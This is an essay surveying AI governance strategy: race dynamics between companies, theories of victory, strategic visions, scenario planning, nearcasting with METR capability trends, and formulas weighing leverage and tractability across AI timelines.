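- Whoever wins the race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each company 1,000 points.
- If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100 points and the loser 20.
- If both companies stop, each gains 50 points.

Winning is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 points on average, and losing is worth −82. If both race and each is equally likely to win, each can expect −46. The company's expected results are:

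| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 50 | −82 |
| Company races | −10 | −46 |

In this example, winning the race is bad even for the winner, but a company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too. Both may therefore race even though they understand the danger and would prefer to stop together. To stop, they also need to trust each other or have some way to check that the other has stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged this kind of competitive pressure.

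Appreciating the risk is not necessary either, because a law or a chip shortage could stop a company that saw no danger. But it affects what would prevent a race. If the chance of disaster were zero, the company would race even if its rival had stopped, because it would gain 100 points instead of 50. Only compulsion or a large enough reward could stop it. Once both companies see the danger, credible assurances might be enough.

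### The case for having one

Katzke and Bullock think AI governance as a whole should work from theories of victory. They define a theory of victory as an endgame plus a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is "existential security", meaning that AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to decide carefully what future they want. They want the expected time before failure to be several hundred or several thousand years, and they rule out endgames that would lock humanity into a bad or even mediocre future.

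The strategy has to be plausible and actionable, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier does not count. It should also work under different conditions, which probably means matching different endgames and strategies to different circumstances, like a playbook.

They argue that working toward one outcome is easier than avoiding several. Chess beginners, for example, often learn one standard arrangement of their pieces instead of studying every opening trap. Stating endgames openly would also help organizations notice when theirs are incompatible.

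Convergence Analysis's main precedent is nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein and, for a time, the physicist Edward Teller called for a world government. In 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could secure peace by using its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm, through one or two wars if necessary. Einstein rejected preventive war because even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins.

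Katzke and Bullock see parallels with two proposals for AI. A moratorium would stop development beyond some threshold by international agreement, but would need unprecedented coordination. An "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled system or agency, would use advanced AI to enforce existential security, but might make its designers' mistakes permanent. Their third candidate, defensive acceleration, would speed up protective technologies so that defense stays ahead of attack. It has no nuclear parallel, because a nuclear weapon can deter an attack but can't stop one already under way. It is also not always possible to tell in advance which technologies will favor defenders. Katzke and Bullock do not choose among the three.

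The nuclear precedent gives their argument only limited support. People proposed clear endgames, but none came about. The world has relied on deterrence and partial agreements, and has so far avoided nuclear war without reaching existential security. A critic could conclude that managing risk is a continual process with no endgame.

Katzke and Bullock reply that if an existential risk is more than negligible, catastrophe is almost certain given enough time. This is correct if the risk stays constant. At 1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving for a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving for five centuries. But if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%. Continual management could therefore succeed if it kept improving fast enough. An endgame that met Katzke and Bullock's own standard would give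 humanity time to plan, but it wouldn't be permanently safe. With a constant risk and an expected thousand years before failure, the chance of failure within those thousand years is about 63%.

A better objection is that it is too early to choose an endgame. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, RAND similarly advises the United States to spend money now to preserve its options, because the best course is uncertain.

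Katzke and Bullock partly anticipate this by recommending measures that serve several theories of victory when none is clearly best. But anyone who wants to keep options open still has to decide which ones matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a path on which countries first develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI, an "off switch", and may later use it to halt frontier development. A government that waits for clear evidence before helping to build the switch may lose the option of a timely halt. Uncertainty is a good reason to describe several endgames rather than commit to one, so that people can see which of them today's decisions would rule out.

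### How goals depend on the vision behind them

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares nine such possibilities. The report is undated but probably comes from the winter of 2025–26, because IAPS lists it between *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, which Delaney published on 9 December 2025, and an article on the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026.

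Delaney and colleagues use "strategic vision" to mean a high-level view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI, which is close to a theory of victory. They consider how each vision would address three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. They also rate how feasible each vision is, though they describe these ratings as subjective. BlueDot's course page *Visions of Victory* explains that the visions differ in whether governments or private companies are in control and in how centralized development is.

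Delaney and colleagues then ask which policy objectives would be desirable under which visions. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them. A stolen model could undermine a national project, an international agreement or a private company's lead. They find that a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power, although they do not say that it would be worthless there.

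Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* helps explain the difference by describing the conditions that different plans require. Under "dominance", the United States develops powerful AI first and uses its advantage to control how others develop it. It needs a large lead, or AI that is easy to control, so that it has time to make its systems safe before deploying them. Under "standardization", several countries develop AI under common rules, and inspectors check compliance. This plan requires that no uncooperative country be far ahead. Export controls that widened the American lead would therefore help dominance, but could damage standardization if the United States then saw less reason to accept inspections.

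Cybersecurity might matter less for Parikh's "Immunization" plan, which resembles defensive acceleration. The plan works better when AI spreads quickly, because the benefits and defenses then reach more people. Strict security could slow that spread, though companies can still share defensive tools while protecting their most dangerous models.

Some of the disagreement Muehlhauser found may have the same source. Two people could agree on every effect of export controls and still disagree about whether the controls are good, because one hopes for American dominance and the other for a treaty. Rethink Priorities asked the same respondents about theories of victory and goals, so we might be able to learn from its data how often this happens.

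Cybersecurity is a relatively safe goal because there is broad agreement on it, but security alone would not complete any of the plans. Parikh doubts that there are many good, mutually compatible intermediate goals, and wants people to explain their actions in terms of specific plans. The choice of plan depends on facts that nobody yet knows. According to Delaney and colleagues, two of the main uncertainties are how fast AI will progress and how much it will transform geopolitics, so new evidence about either could change which goals are worth pursuing.

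## Starting from possible futures: exploration, nearcasting and leverage

In the exploration frame, researchers gather such evidence before settling on a goal. Stein-Perlman argues that a clearer understanding of the parts of the world and its future that seem important will probably help strategy even without a goal. The central subjects are the future of AI, the actors who will shape it and the effects of what they might do. Stein-Perlman tentatively adds more remote subjects, such as digital minds and anthropics (the study of what observers can infer from their own existence).

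The main reason to explore before choosing a goal is that an early choice narrows what a researcher looks at. The researcher who set out to slow China, for example, thought first of chip exports. Exploration can also produce useful concepts that nobody knew to look for, such as the alignment tax, or a map of the events, actions, uncertainties and variables that matter.

A researcher who explores this way may never finish, because almost any fact about AI could matter to somebody and the essay has no rule for when to stop. A partial remedy is to ask at the start which answers would lead someone to act differently. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how many advanced chips China will make in 2030. The estimate is useful if a funder would support work on a treaty at a high number and work on export controls at a low one, but not if the funder would support the same project either way. But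 a researcher who applied this test strictly would never look for new concepts, because their uses appear only later. It may be better to explore for a fixed period and then name a decision that the results affect.

Exploration also takes time to produce useful results. Stein-Perlman notes that it mainly increases people's influence over worlds in which powerful AI arrives late. If powerful AI arrives next year, exploration that takes two years will come too late to help.

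### Scenario planning

Forecasting belongs to the exploration frame, and its record on AI is weak. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance, although an analysis of other AI questions on the site was more favorable. In a tournament on existential risks, experts and skilled forecasters debated for months without coming to agree on the risk from AI. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends adding scenario planning, which tests strategies across several plausible futures.

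An explorer asks what the future may be like, while a scenario planner already has some strategies and wants to know in which futures each would work. The planner builds scenarios by choosing a few "strategic parameters", which are uncertain features of the world that affect what people should do, and combining their possible values. In an example from Convergence Analysis, human-level AI may arrive in about five years, in about 20, or not soon enough to disrupt business as usual, and making AI safe may be easy, moderately hard or very hard, which gives nine scenarios. Martin, Bullock and Katzke's comparison of three governance strategies, which produced a playbook, has the same structure.

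Considering parameters together can reveal things a planner would miss by studying them separately. For example, someone might prefer AI in 20 years to AI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. Yet if alignment is easy, AI in five years may be the better outcome because of its benefits.

However, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield whose parameters allowed 486 scenarios, so they mostly examined parameters one at a time rather than in combination. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computational method to reduce the combinations to four scenarios, so the quality of those scenarios is limited by the quality of the experts' forecasts.

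Scenario planning also requires prediction. If a strategy works in five of nine scenarios, a planner still has to judge how likely those five are, but now knows which forecast is needed.

### Nearcasting

Nearcasting avoids having to consider many scenarios by starting with one. Stein-Perlman takes the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who defines it as trying to answer the main strategic questions about transformative AI while assuming that the key events happen "in a world that is otherwise relatively similar to today's". In one version of this assumption, companies build transformative AI soon, using methods like their current ones.

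Stein-Perlman asks these questions, in this order:

1. What would a near future in which someone could develop powerful AI look like?
2. What goals should we have in that world?
3. What important actions could the relevant actors take there, and what facts make those actions possible?
4. What interventions are available there?
5. How should we expect the real world to differ from it?
6. How do those differences change our goals and the available interventions?

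Stein-Perlman quotes an example from Karnofsky that illustrates the third question. Magma, a fictional AI company, could ease the pressure to race by making deals with its competitors, from sharing information to merging. Such deals could become easier once Magma looks likely to win. When Karnofsky wrote, companies seemed to have very different ideas about which of them would matter in the end, so they had less reason to deal. The deals therefore depend on what companies believe about who will win, and a strategist can ask whether those beliefs are likely to converge and whether anyone could make that happen sooner.

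The last two questions are needed because the imagined world is only a starting point, and a researcher who stops at the fourth question has a plan for a world that may never exist. Stein-Perlman values nearcasting partly because it makes people notice how they expect the future to differ from the present and why that matters.

Nearcasting can obscure slow change. It assumes that AI goes from ordinary to transformative while everything else stays much the same, which implies a fast transition, and the speed of the transition is one of the most disputed questions in the field. It also makes it easy to forget institutions that don't exist yet. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses the related bet that AI will barely change the world until extremely advanced agents arrive. The paper sets out the case for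 that bet, including the argument that people already working on AI risk would be unusually well placed to help in such a world. It argues that the case is not compelling, partly because today's systems already seem close to the kinds that could power important changes.

In late 2026, the "soon" part of the assumption looks stronger than it did when Stein-Perlman wrote. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If the trend held, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, reaching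 around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in late 2027.

The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend's implications are less clear for work that no computer can grade. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how AI performs inside companies.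 He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These results matter a lot for predicting when AI will take over research, because choosing what to study is a matter of judgment.

The other part of the assumption, that the world will be much like today's, now depends heavily on when "today" is. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what follows from METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and researchers' labor is only one of the things needed to find them, so doubling the overall speed of progress would take a much larger boost to labor. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, very tentatively puts that boost at about tenfold. A 2022 nearcast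 in which human researchers do most of the work would already be out of date.

People outside the leading AI companies may not know what today's world is like. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nearcasting is attractive because the present is easier to describe than the future, but secrecy weakens that advantage inside the companies, where the important events are likely to happen. The best response is to repeat the nearcast often and to estimate conditions inside the leading companies as part of it.

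### Leverage and the case for short timelines

A nearcaster can study one possible world without having to show that it is the one most worth studying. Leverage helps people choose which worlds to study. Stein-Perlman uses "possible world" to mean a way things might go that meets some condition, such as "human-level AI appears around 2030". Ideally, people would prioritize the worlds with the highest product of probability and leverage, where leverage is how much better a world would go if they worked on it. A world where human-level AI appears in 2050 has more leverage than one where it appears in the year 3000, because almost nothing anyone does now would predictably affect the latter.

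Stein-Perlman tentatively gives extra weight to worlds with short timelines, on four premises.

**They are more foreseeable.** We know more about the companies, governments and technology of the next few years than about those of the 2040s, so a plan for the near future is more likely to fit what happens. This is the safest of the four, although the forecasting record shows that even the near future may be hard to foresee.

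**Futures in which AI arrives soon are easier to affect.** If AI takes decades, many other people will influence it, and today's efforts will be a small part of the total. But some efforts need time to have an effect. A new law, university department or treaty may take five years to produce results, so someone who works on those has more influence if AI arrives later.

**Short-timeline worlds are more neglected.** The AI strategy field will probably grow, and governments and others will do more planning of their own. One extra researcher therefore adds more in a world where AI arrives before that happens. This argument depends on the total effort a world receives before AI arrives, so it can hold even if most researchers today already focus on short timelines. But if they do, the next researcher to join them will add less.

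**Later people can work on later worlds.** Someone who works on 2030 now can leave work on 2040 to people in the 2030s, who will have better information. Nobody can do the work for 2030 after that year has passed. This argument applies to research that someone could do equally well later, but not to projects that have to start early.

Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument for worlds where AI advances suddenly, because the field would have less time to prepare once the danger is clear. Other considerations favor worlds where the current approach to AI continues and powerful systems need a lot of resources, because people can plan for those better. Within a given world, leverage may also be higher at certain decisions, in the blind spots of important actors, and around the first few uses of powerful AI.

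### The chance of victory

Another factor is how likely the world is to go well without help. Help makes little difference if either success or failure is already almost certain. To turn this into a formula, Stein-Perlman assumes that each world ends in either victory or doom, that work steadily increases the world's preparedness, and that the chance of victory is a logistic (S-shaped) function of preparedness.

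Let *x* be preparedness and *p* the chance of victory. In suitable units,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The gain from a little more work is the slope of this curve:

d*p*/d*x* = e^(−*x*) / (1 + e^(−*x*))² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The last step holds because 1 − *p* equals e^(−*x*) / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The slope is greatest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Dividing the slope by 0.25 gives **4*p*(1 − *p*)**, the tractability of any world relative to one with a 50% chance of victory.

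| Chance of victory *p* | Relative tractability 4*p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |

The formula is symmetric, so a world with a 99% chance of victory also scores 0.04. Work that would raise a 50% chance to 52.5% would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.1%.

An invented example shows how this can change priorities. World A is 30% likely and has a 50% chance of victory. World B is 50% likely but has only a 10% chance of victory. (Other worlds make up the remaining 20%.) If the two are otherwise equal, multiplying probability by tractability gives:

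- World A: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30
- World B: 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.18

World A ranks first although it is less likely. But if the chance of victory in world B were 20%, its score would be 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.32, and world B would rank first. Experts disagree about the risk from AI by far more than ten percentage points, and Stein-Perlman admits he is confused about the chance of victory in different worlds. The formula is therefore more useful for showing why an estimate matters than for ranking worlds.

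The formula also fails if a "world" is really a mixture of cases, because a mixture of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Suppose "AI in 2030" covers two equally likely cases, one in which alignment is so hard that the chance of victory is 1%, and one in which it is so easy that the chance is 99%. The average chance is 50%, so the formula gives a tractability of 1. But work achieves very little in either case, so the true tractability is 0.04, and the formula overstates the value of the work by a factor of 25.

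Dividing worlds more finely fixes this example but creates another problem. If a researcher knew everything that affected the outcome, nearly every world would have a chance of victory close to 0 or 1, and the formula would make almost all of them look hopeless or safe. Stein-Perlman leaves open how to relate the chance of victory to tractability.

Tractability also depends on the choice of curve. Stein-Perlman weakly suspects that the true distribution has heavier tails than the logistic, which can make desperate worlds less tractable at a given chance of victory. With a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, for example, a world with a 10% chance of victory would score about 0.10, compared with 0.36 under the logistic.

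Stein-Perlman also has several caveats about assigning work to particular worlds. Research that is useful in one future is usually useful in some others, and work for 2030 should be almost as good for 2031. Influence depends on the person and the intervention. Public attention to AI may drown out a small group's efforts or amplify them. Stein-Perlman is also unsure what would follow if we lived in a simulation. Returns to work on any one world presumably diminish, so the community should spread its efforts even if each person specializes.

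### What success would be worth

The formula treats every victory as equally valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, drops that assumption. It argues that the value of work against AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less if a small group of people is then likely to seize control. Stein-Perlman had partly accounted for this by giving short timelines more weight to the extent that longer ones bring more existential risk from other sources.

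The note's two authors, Mia and Will, compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, they estimate the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining between value systems. Multiplying the four gives the value of a future without takeover, relative to one in which all four go well:

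| Full automation of AI research by | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's listed probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.)

Mia and Will both rate 2035 highest. The main problem with 2027 is that a sudden leap in AI could let very few people take power, while the main problem with 2045 is that China and other authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. Mia's 2035 figure is 29% higher than her 2027 figure, and Will's is 54% higher. If someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world, they should work on 2027 instead only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Mia's numbers, or 1.54 on Will's. This leaves aside how likely each date is.

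Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this threshold. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start organizations or train people. Forethought advises them to focus on worlds closer to 2035, when they may also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labor. It tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, to look further ahead, to around 2045. Their work matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which seems more likely with more time to prepare.

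This challenges the premise that short timelines are easier to influence. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. A funder who can invest and wait has more influence if timelines are long, unless the problem becomes so crowded that extra money achieves little.

The note and the formula also differ on risk. Forethought counts the higher risk on short timelines as an advantage for work on them, because there is more risk to remove. Under Stein-Perlman's formula, higher risk increases tractability only while victory is more likely than not. If the chance of victory were 10% on short timelines and 40% on longer ones, tractability would be 0.36 and 0.96 respectively. People who think early AI would almost certainly end in disaster may therefore have less reason to concentrate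 on it than people who are moderately worried, unless they know of an intervention, such as a pause, that could greatly change the odds.

Mia and Will put little trust in their own numbers, several of which they call "illegible guesses". They first expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much longer timelines raise the chance of Chinese dominance. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make 2027 come out best. They think their main contribution is the idea that people should count the value of success, which holds even if every figure in the table is wrong.

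Supporters of a focus on short timelines can also reply that it sacrifices less than it seems to, because work that prepares for AI arriving early usually helps if it arrives late. A test that catches deceptive AI in 2027 may still be useful in 2035, as may the skills of the people who built it. The reverse is less often true, since a ten-year project produces little if AI arrives in two. Forethought agrees that work on short timelines builds a research community that could later turn to other problems, but it points out that postponing all the work for later worlds would mean missing some opportunities. A strong AI safety community in China would take many years to build, and a future politician may need support in a state race now to hold national office in 2035.
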